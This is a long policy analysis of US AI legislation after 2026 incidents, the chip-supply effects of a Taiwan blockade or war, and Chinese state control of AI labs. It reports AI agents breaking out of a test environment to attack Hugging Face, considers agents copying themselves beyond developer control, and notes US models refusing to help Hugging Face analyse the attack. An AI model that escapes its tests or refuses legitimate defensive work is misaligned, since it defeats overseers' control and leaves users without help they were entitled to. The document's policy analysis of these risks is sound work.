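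The dates suggest that the attack triggered both bills, but the case is weak for FRONTIER and stronger for the kill switch bill. Obernolte and Trahan had released FRONTIER's provisions on June 4 as part of a 269-page draft, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The attack may still have sped up the bill, since the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) names the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the kill switch bill, along with the "awkward" use of an export law to stop Anthropic's models.

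In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 30, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have triggered it.

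Congress showed little urgency. The House Science Committee approved eleven bills drawn from the June draft over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote, and that several senators said their party's policy lunch on September 15 had barely touched on AI regulation.

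On September 29, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The Force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The accord behind this deadline is not legally enforceable, so a company that missed the deadline would mostly risk the president's displeasure, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how damaging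 that can be.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two weeks later, House Democrats elected Lieu, the vice chair of their caucus, to become its chair in January. New and revised bills followed within a month of the election, including the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on December 3.

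### What each bill would let officials do

These are the main proposals as they stood in early December. None had become law.

| Bill | What the government could stop or direct | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | No testing; companies report incidents |
| American AI Security Act | A company would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before release | The NSA |
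| FRONTIER Act | Commerce could suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Private organizations that Commerce licenses |
| MONITOR Act | The government would have to approve an advanced model before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce could block a release or halt a model in an emergency, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

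The kill-switch bill would probably not have covered the attack that inspired it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu's supporters could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and that the agents had left the test before they did any harm, but OpenAI would still have a good argument that the bill didn't apply.

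Its thresholds may also cause problems. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue threshold applies to each model separately, a new model could be exempt for its first year, when officials know the least about it. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the system, but one of the largest labs could afford to contest the order for some time.

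The FRONTIER Act defines the danger most precisely. In the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The model must also have done one of three things:

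- helped someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The secretary of commerce could act when such a risk was "present or impending". The secretary would not have to wait for 50 deaths, but would have to argue that harm on that scale was foreseeable. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" even if no damage results, so the July attack would fit that category more easily than it would justify an emergency order.

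Two exclusions in the definition matter for a state AGI program. A fall in share prices does not count as lost property, so a market panic like the one over DeepSeek could not by itself justify an order. The definition also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so if Congress passed this text and a president later started a government AGI project, the bill's strongest emergency power might not apply to the project's own work.

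Trahan revised the bill in November so that states could keep stricter laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, who consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim says this would make the Trump administration's current approach official, which is partly right, since the administration held back one finished model in June and pulled two others from the market. But a licensing law would include published criteria and a process that a company could challenge, whereas Anthropic never got a detailed public explanation of the jailbreak.

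The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release, which would cover the gap Wallich complained about. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to others. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources that go into them, and could require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's November outline has a narrower limit. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

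The sponsors describe the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the rest of the proposal would take 18 months. CAISI would need far more staff. If thezvi's figure of $15 million is right, CAISI's budget is less than the maximum daily fine under the kill-switch bill.

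Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the job to the NSA instead. Their American AI Security Act would make the June executive order's voluntary 30-day test compulsory, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Trahan wants AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than in the national security agencies. She has the better argument on conflicts of interest, because the NSA uses these models itself and would be recommending changes to products it might want for its own operations.

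All five bills would give officials some kind of veto, but none, as described, would let them order a lab to build a particular model, work for the military or merge with a competitor. The bills would therefore restrict labs while giving the state limited control over them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the state more control, because it would place officials inside every frontier lab and let them set the speed of research. Those officials would learn a great deal about how to run a lab, and a later president could loosen the limits for a favored company.

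Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They define superintelligence partly as AI that can match human cognitive performance, which is broad enough to include AGI. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to have a federal charter. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need theirs from Congress, with renewal every ten years and board seats for labor and the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework doesn't define "AI company". Her plan would give the state more control over the industry than any other proposal listed here, though shareholders would still own the companies.

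### The case on each side

House Speaker Mike Johnson summarized the administration's reasoning in September. He said the companies could choose to slow down, but "we cannot have a moratorium" because "we will lose our edge to China". This objection is weaker against the kill-switch bill and FRONTIER, which would stop particular systems or companies in an emergency and let everyone else keep working. It is stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials slow a lab that had done nothing wrong, and against the Sanders and Casar ban.

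David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had complained earlier that the leading labs wanted complicated rules that only they could follow. The bills' sponsors have tried to address this complaint. FRONTIER's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says lets smaller companies avoid unnecessary red tape.

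Trump also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. This was partly true in practice, since export controls took two Anthropic models off the market within days. But using export controls this way depends on a stretched reading of a foreign trade law, and the controls applied to Anthropic's products, not its laboratory.

Supporters of the bills, such as Jacobs, argue that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments and ...". Some supporters also borrow the administration's language. Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backs the kill switch, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted that companies with reliable shutdown systems would win customers sooner. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called shutdown powers necessary "to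 guarantee American leadership in AI". If they are right, restriction would speed up deployment, but nobody has shown that customers are holding back because there is no off switch.

Many Republicans took positions between those of Johnson and the sponsors. Hawley said the administration was already testing models informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it", through an Energy Department program. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself.

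The split between Congress and the executive branch is therefore less clear than the bills and speeches suggest. Congress drafted the strictest bills but passed none of them. The executive branch rejected licensing in writing, then decided when three models could be on the market. Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

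States can act without him. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Lieu uses this as leverage with the industry, asking whether it wants one federal law or fifty state laws.

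### What voters said

Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. The press release does not include the question wording. A shutdown requirement is easy to support when nobody mentions its drawbacks, so the poll is probably better evidence that few people object than that many care strongly.

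The midterms provide better evidence of how strongly the public felt. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. But the exit poll combined AI and data centers in one question, so a voter angry about electricity prices would have given the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents.

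The earlier AP-NORC result, that about 8 in 10 Americans think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, is more relevant, but it doesn't measure support for a government takeover. People can want the government to regulate AI, as it regulates aircraft safety, without wanting it to own AI companies.

### From a small accident to a deadly one

None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 came near FRONTIER's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Washington responded to these alarming accidents, which had almost no victims, by writing bills, opening inquiries and signing a voluntary accord. An accident that killed a thousand people would not necessarily bring a larger version of the same response, because past responses have not always been proportional to the harm. The anthrax letters killed five people and changed federal spending for more than a decade, while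 NotPetya cost billions of dollars and changed little in American law.

The number of incidents may matter as much as their size. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed officials. By that reasoning, another small accident could have more effect than the first, and officials facing a large one would already have some idea of what was happening.

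The strongest lesson from 2026 is that if a deadly accident happened in the spring of 2027, Congress would already have several finished or nearly finished bills, each with an emergency power to stop a model. After September 11, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in six weeks and federalized airport screening in ten. A president who had called the danger a hoax would find it much harder to veto a shutdown power just after people had died. The first new law would then probably be restrictive, because members have already written restrictive bills. Nobody has introduced a comparable bill for a state AGI program, although the 2024 recommendation for one still exists.

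The incidents provide much less evidence about what would happen if a company could not stop its own agents. OpenAI was able to pause its training in September, which left officials with little to order. A kill switch works only on computers the developer controls. If agents had copied themselves elsewhere, or the model had open weights, the government would have to fight the agents, and it would need capable AI to do that.

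Hugging Face had a small version of this problem in July, when American models kept refusing to help it analyze the attack because its requests looked too much like hacking. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own servers. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that the United States needs open models as good as China's. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict such models instead. He told Kahn and Forlini that governments would then be obliged to defend people themselves, and suggested that they may have to build frontier AI to do so.

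Trager's argument describes the most direct route from an accident to a government program. The government would start with restrictions, as most of the bills propose, and only later have to develop something itself. The result might be a defensive service with a few good models, far short of an effort to build AGI. But a government that had shut down the open models and promised to protect every hospital and water company would have a lasting reason to keep its own AI at least as good as the attackers'.

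## A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it

A war over Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of AI chips, unlike an AI accident or a rival's breakthrough. American AI companies would have to manage with the computers they already had. The shortage would give the government a strong reason to take charge of those computers, but it would also slow the research the government might want to speed up.

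### How much comes from Taiwan

Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers in 2022, and South Korea had the rest, according to Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. (Logic chips do the calculating, and a smaller number means a newer manufacturing process.) The commonly cited figure of about 90 percent comes from their 2021 report, which put Taiwan's share at 92 percent in 2019. For AI chips, dependence on Taiwan is probably closer to the older figure, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for their main AI chips. In a May op-ed, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the island "the factory floor" for American leadership in AI.

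TSMC has been moving some production to Phoenix, Arizona, where its first plant began volume production in late 2024 with a 4-nanometer process. AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors from the plant, and Apple expects it to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). Nvidia has made AI chips there too, but its newest line, Rubin, needs a 3-nanometer process. The second plant should start making 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC won't begin installing equipment in the third plant until September 2027.

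On December 4, President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona expansion. TSMC's $265 billion plan includes ten chip plants, two advanced packaging plants and a research center, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In 2025, when the plan was smaller, TSMC said that Arizona would eventually hold about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips, but most of that capacity is years away.

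Packaging is a second bottleneck. An AI chip can't be used until a factory joins it to stacks of fast memory, and TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. When Nvidia presented its first Arizona-made wafer of AI chips in October 2025, the chips still had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. Intel and packaging companies in South Korea could take over some of the work in a war, but customers would need months to adapt their designs.

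The memory comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. The third large supplier, Micron, is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. A war that endangered shipping across the region could therefore cut off the memory needed to turn an Arizona plant's chips into AI accelerators, even if the plant kept working.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could put pressure on Taiwan through a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion, which differ greatly in violence and in their effect on chip supplies. In a quarantine, China's coast guard and customs service control traffic to the island as if they were enforcing domestic law. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a scenario in which Beijing demands customs declarations from ships bound for Taiwan and boards some of them. A blockade is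 a military operation to cut the island off, and international law treats it as an act of war. In an invasion, China would also land troops on the island.

Chips are light and valuable and usually leave Taiwan by air, so a quarantine of the ports would not stop them directly, but it would threaten the power supply of the factories that make them. Taiwan imports about 95 percent of its energy, and natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity. CSIS ran 26 wargames of a blockade for a 2025 study and found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point, with gas lasting about ten days. China could badly damage chip production without firing at a factory, and could lift the quarantine before the United States had decided whether it was at war.

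CSIS's earlier study of an invasion, published in 2023, covered 24 games set in 2026. In most of them Taiwan survived, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft within a few weeks. The result depended on Taiwan resisting, the United States joining the fight immediately and American aircraft using bases in Japan. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. The games left out nuclear weapons, so they can't show whether the United States or China would accept such losses without using them.

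Estimates of the economic cost vary with what they include. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of yearly economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or knock-on effects. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, and a blockade about half as much. Bloomberg assumed that a war would stop the supply of Taiwan's advanced chips, disrupt regional shipping and bring heavy trade restrictions. Both estimates predate much of the current spending on data centers, so they probably understate what American investors would lose.

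### The supply shock

If shipments from Taiwan stopped completely, the computers already installed would keep running, and the number in operation would still grow for a few months, because many chips are on their way to data centers or waiting for power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which about 16 million were in operation. If sales had stopped then, installing the rest would have added about 25 percent to the working stock. After that, growth would depend on factories in Arizona and on Samsung and Intel.

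Replacing TSMC's factories would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with the help of experienced engineers from Taiwan. China could not simply take over the factories in Taiwan either. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invader would find them inoperable because they depend on a constant supply of materials, software and technical help from Japan, Europe and the United States.

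Research would go on without new chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance by about two-thirds each year. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. With no new chips to buy, a lab would have to take computing away from its paying customers to train a larger model.

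Existing chips would then become scarce. A government can ordinarily buy more computing power, so it is hard to justify taking it from someone else. If no new chips were arriving, a president could much more easily make the findings of scarcity that the Defense Production Act requires for allocating a resource, and priority orders would let the Pentagon's work go ahead of commercial jobs.

The government could choose which lab got to train a large model by sending those orders to a few cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. The government would not need to seize a lab, and a lab that refused to cooperate could lose its computing power to one that agreed.

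### What pooling would be worth

A national project could gain at most *T* × log₂(1/*s*) months of normal growth in computing, where *s* is one developer's share of the country's frontier computing and *T* is the number of months computing normally takes to double. Pooling all of that computing would multiply the developer's supply by 1/*s*, which would otherwise take log₂(1/*s*) doublings.

If the developer has a 20 percent share, pooling gives it five times as much computing. That is about 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months of growth if each doubling takes seven months. The seven-month figure comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, which fits a trend to chip sales since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a slower estimate, in which new capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that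 rate, pooling equals about 21 months of growth, because the same jump in computing takes longer to reach when normal growth is slower.

| Developer's share of computing | Gain from pooling | Months of growth if T = 7 | Months of growth if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 times | 23 | 30 |
| 20 percent | 5 times | 16 | 21 |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 7 | 9 |

Both growth figures measure quarterly chip sales, not installed chips. When sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the installed stock comes to grow at nearly the same rate, so nine months is a reasonable value for *T*. But that figure is for the whole world, and American growth may be faster or slower.

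A share of 20 percent may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or at most 1.3 million each on average. The five big cloud owners held 71 percent of the working stock, or about 11 million. On average, each of the three labs therefore used no more than about 12 percent of what those owners held, though the largest lab's share would be higher.

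Pooling would yield much less than the formula implies. The stock includes Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which need different software, so spreading one training run across all of them would take a great deal of work. The chips also sit in many buildings, some of them abroad, and training works best when thousands of chips share very fast connections. Moving them to one site would take months, and running a million H100s there, with their cooling and networking, would take roughly 1.4 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

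Most of the stock is also in use already. Google rents out much of its computing or uses it for other products, so that share is unavailable even to its own lab, DeepMind. A government that took every chip during a war would shut down AI services that banks, hospitals and its own agencies depend on. If it could raise one developer's share of the national stock from 20 to 50 percent, that developer would have 2.5 times its previous supply, equal to about 12 months of growth at the current rate.

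The formula leaves out the labs' unpublished methods, which a joint project could combine along with their chips. Combining those methods might be worth as much as the hardware, if competitors were willing to share secrets they had guarded for years.

Pooling also gives only a one-time gain. In the 20 percent example, the project would have more computing for the first 21 months than the developer would have had without the war or the pooling, and less after that. If only half the stock were usable, the project would fall behind after a year. A war over Taiwan could therefore bring AGI closer only if AGI were already close, and a government that thought AGI was five years away would do better to spend its effort on new chip factories.

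### Mobilization against delay

War strengthens the case for a state AGI program. In wartime, Congress gives presidents money and powers that it would otherwise refuse, and the foreign attack would deflect blame from the labs. The armed forces would want better AI for intelligence, targeting and cyberdefense. A project that had looked like a seizure of private property would become a way to allocate scarce supplies, much as Wilson's railroad administration allocated freight cars.

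But a military at war wants tools it can use within weeks. The Manhattan Project competed with tanks and ships for materials, and for its first months it had a lower priority rating than they did. General Leslie Groves secured the authority to use the top rating when he took charge in September 1942, but copper was still so scarce that the project borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for its magnets. A state AGI program would compete with drones, ships and communications for chips, and officials who expected the war to last a month would have little patience for a project that needed two years.

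A war with China would also make a secret national AGI project harder to staff. In 2024 the think tank MacroPolo reported that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Many are now American citizens, and many others would have good reason to want Beijing to lose. Security officials would probably still keep some of them out of the project, and others would leave because they felt under suspicion. Groves had similar security concerns about foreign-born physicists on the Manhattan Project, but he relied on them heavily.

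A war over Taiwan could also endanger American data centers. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. China has longer-range weapons, but a missile strike on the American mainland would risk nuclear war, so a cyberattack on the electricity supply is more likely. In 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water and communications networks, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis. Concentrating the nation's best chips at a few sites to speed up training would make those sites better targets.

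The most likely outcome is more state control and slower AI development overall. The government would decide who got computing power, and one lab or a group of labs might advance quickly for a year or so while the rest of the industry stalled. State control would be easier to sustain than rapid progress, because the chip shortage that justified the control could last until new factories opened.

A quarantine that ended after a few weeks would probably lead to a much smaller government response than a blockade or war. Washington would have reason to stockpile chips, subsidize packaging plants and press TSMC to move faster. Those measures would speed up AI development without giving officials any say in what the labs build.

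### Whether the AGI race could cause the war

Fear of American AI could also drive Beijing to act against Taiwan, in which case the AI policy would come before the war rather than after it. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe such a scenario, called "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*.

In this scenario, China sees the American lead in AI as a growing military advantage. American export controls deny it advanced chips, and its leaders fear that falling behind permanently would bring economic decline and weaken their hold on power. They conclude that waiting only makes their position worse. Beijing might then step up its efforts to control Taiwan, including by threatening force, and the conflict could escalate out of control. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor,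 when American sanctions convinced its government that war was better than decline.

An attack on Taiwan would make some sense as a way to slow the United States, because Taiwan makes the chips that the American lead depends on. Beijing could have this motive even if it overestimated that lead. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and that they might launch a preventive attack out of fear of a decisive weapon that nobody could build.

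TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise that followed this logic. After the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that the odds of an invasion of Taiwan had gone up. This is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would behave, because the moderator was applying an assumption about Beijing, and the game's designers, who expect dangerous AGI soon, built their views into its rules.

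Pavel and colleagues set out to describe extreme outcomes, interviewed mostly AI specialists, and don't claim that their scenario is likely. They point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and an economy closely tied to its rival's. They note that the scenario works only if controlling a few key points in the supply chain can stop a rival's progress.

That last assumption looks doubtful, because stopping chip production would hurt both countries but also preserve the American lead. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while the five American cloud owners had about 14 times as much. Even if American computing power stopped growing, China would have to double its own almost four times to catch up. That would take nearly three years at the current world growth rate, or between seven and eight years if each doubling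 took two years. China's factories make less advanced chips and would struggle to get foreign equipment during a war. An attack meant to prevent American AGI within a year or two could therefore leave the United States with most of the world's AI chips and a reason to pool them.

The nuclear argument also counts against an attack. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another, since the defender can hide, disperse and isolate its weapons and the attacker can't rehearse. Delaney similarly doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralize an arsenal before its owner noticed. If Chinese leaders agree, they can accept an American lead in AI without fearing for their survival, but there is a danger that they might not agree.

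It is unclear whether China's leaders think much about AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. It also argues that a state that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might be slow or expensive.

Beijing has reasons to act against Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI. The Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification, China's military has grown much stronger, and Xi Jinping has ordered it to be ready to invade by 2027, according to Lawfare. That order does not mean Beijing has decided to attack. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, American commanders were already warning of an attack by 2027, so the preparations clearly did not begin as a response to an AGI race. Fear of falling behind in AI could still affect the timing of a war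 that Beijing wanted for other reasons, which is much more plausible than the fear causing the war by itself.

### What has happened since 2022

China has held large military exercises around Taiwan since August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited the island. That month it fired missiles over Taiwan and declared danger zones on all sides of it. It held more large exercises in April 2023, twice in 2024, and in April and December 2025. In several, it rehearsed a blockade. Most of the exercises came soon after a political event that had angered Beijing, such as a Taiwanese president's meeting with an American politician, an inauguration or an arms sale.

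Governments responded mainly with military measures. In December 2022 Taiwan announced that conscripts would serve a year instead of four months, and Japan adopted a plan to raise defense spending to 2 percent of GDP. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already pushed both governments toward stronger defenses. The United States sold Taiwan more weapons and sent warships through the strait.

The timing of chip policy mostly did not depend on the exercises. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, with about $53 billion for the semiconductor industry, on August 9, 2022, just after the first exercise, but Congress had passed it before Pelosi landed in Taiwan. TSMC expanded its American plans by $100 billion in March 2025, after Trump threatened tariffs on chips and a month before that year's first exercise. Trump has also accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American semiconductor business, The Korea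 Times notes. None of the exercises led Washington to pool computing power or start a state AGI program.

Those exercises are a weak test of how Washington would respond to a real cutoff, because chips kept leaving Taiwan. They are better evidence on the reverse argument, that pressure over chips could lead Beijing to war. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and repeatedly tightened the rules afterward, which is roughly the pressure that Pavel and colleagues imagine. Beijing retaliated by limiting exports of critical minerals, and it tied its exercises to Taiwanese politics, not to the chip rules. It has not gone to war over several years of restrictions, although a government that expected AGI within months might be less patient.

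Relations between the United States and China looked calmer by late 2026. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Xi told Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan and called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). According to Beijing, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. This is long-standing American wording, and Beijing wants the United States to go further and say it opposes independence, as Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains. Taiwan's stock market still fell 4.4 percent that day.

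The dispute over chips continued. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump Meet in Shenzhen to Stabilize Trade Relations* (2026). Washington was therefore adding to pressure that could increase Chinese fears of falling behind, while its president avoided a quarrel over Taiwan.

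The Arizona plants will gradually reduce the damage a blockade would do to American AI, starting when 3-nanometer production begins in 2027 and more so if packaging follows. A president would then have less reason to ration computing power. He would also have less reason to defend Taiwan, which is why many Taiwanese worry about how much of their chip industry is moving to Phoenix.

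## How a crisis could bring Chinese AI under direct state control

Private companies build most of China's best AI models, but the state already has considerable control over what they release, who may invest in them and whether their researchers can travel. Beijing could tighten these controls in a crisis, so Chinese officials have less reason to take over a lab than American officials, who would have to improvise. None of the AI shocks of 2025 and 2026 led Chinese officials to take one over.

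### Private labs and public money

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent fund their AI work from their large internet businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are much smaller and depend on investors. In October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

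China's government mostly supplies the AI industry with money and infrastructure. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, state-backed labs in several cities, and a national network meant to pool computing from public and private data centers. It credits private firms with most of the industry's progress. It also finds that Beijing talks less about AGI than Washington does and more about using AI in factories and hospitals.

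State money now matters more because foreign investors have pulled back. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Governments have since committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years, which Wang sees as a normal result of a policy Beijing also used for solar panels and electric cars. That policy pays many companies to compete, which is nearly the opposite of a single state program.

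American officials often describe closer ties between Chinese labs and the state. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that Chinese labs give away their models as part of a national strategy backed by state policy and capital, and it devotes an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Some months earlier, the Cairo Review reported no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in the military industry. Both could be right if one lab works with the military and most do not. State funding is also weak evidence of state direction when officials give it to so many rival labs.

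### What officials can already do

China licenses AI models that companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for any service that could sway public opinion, and the service must also uphold "core socialist values". The measures exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the Chinese public, so a lab can train a dangerous model without a license, much as it can in the United States. Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that in July 2026 officials were considering a stricter review that could make labs delay a release or keep a model from foreign users.

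The state can also buy influence cheaply through special management shares, often called golden shares, which give a state investor rights far beyond its stake of about 1 percent. In 2021 one such investor bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Two laws together make it hard for a Chinese lab to refuse officials access to its information, though neither requires a lab to build anything in particular. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 gives the strictest protection to "core data", meaning data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests.

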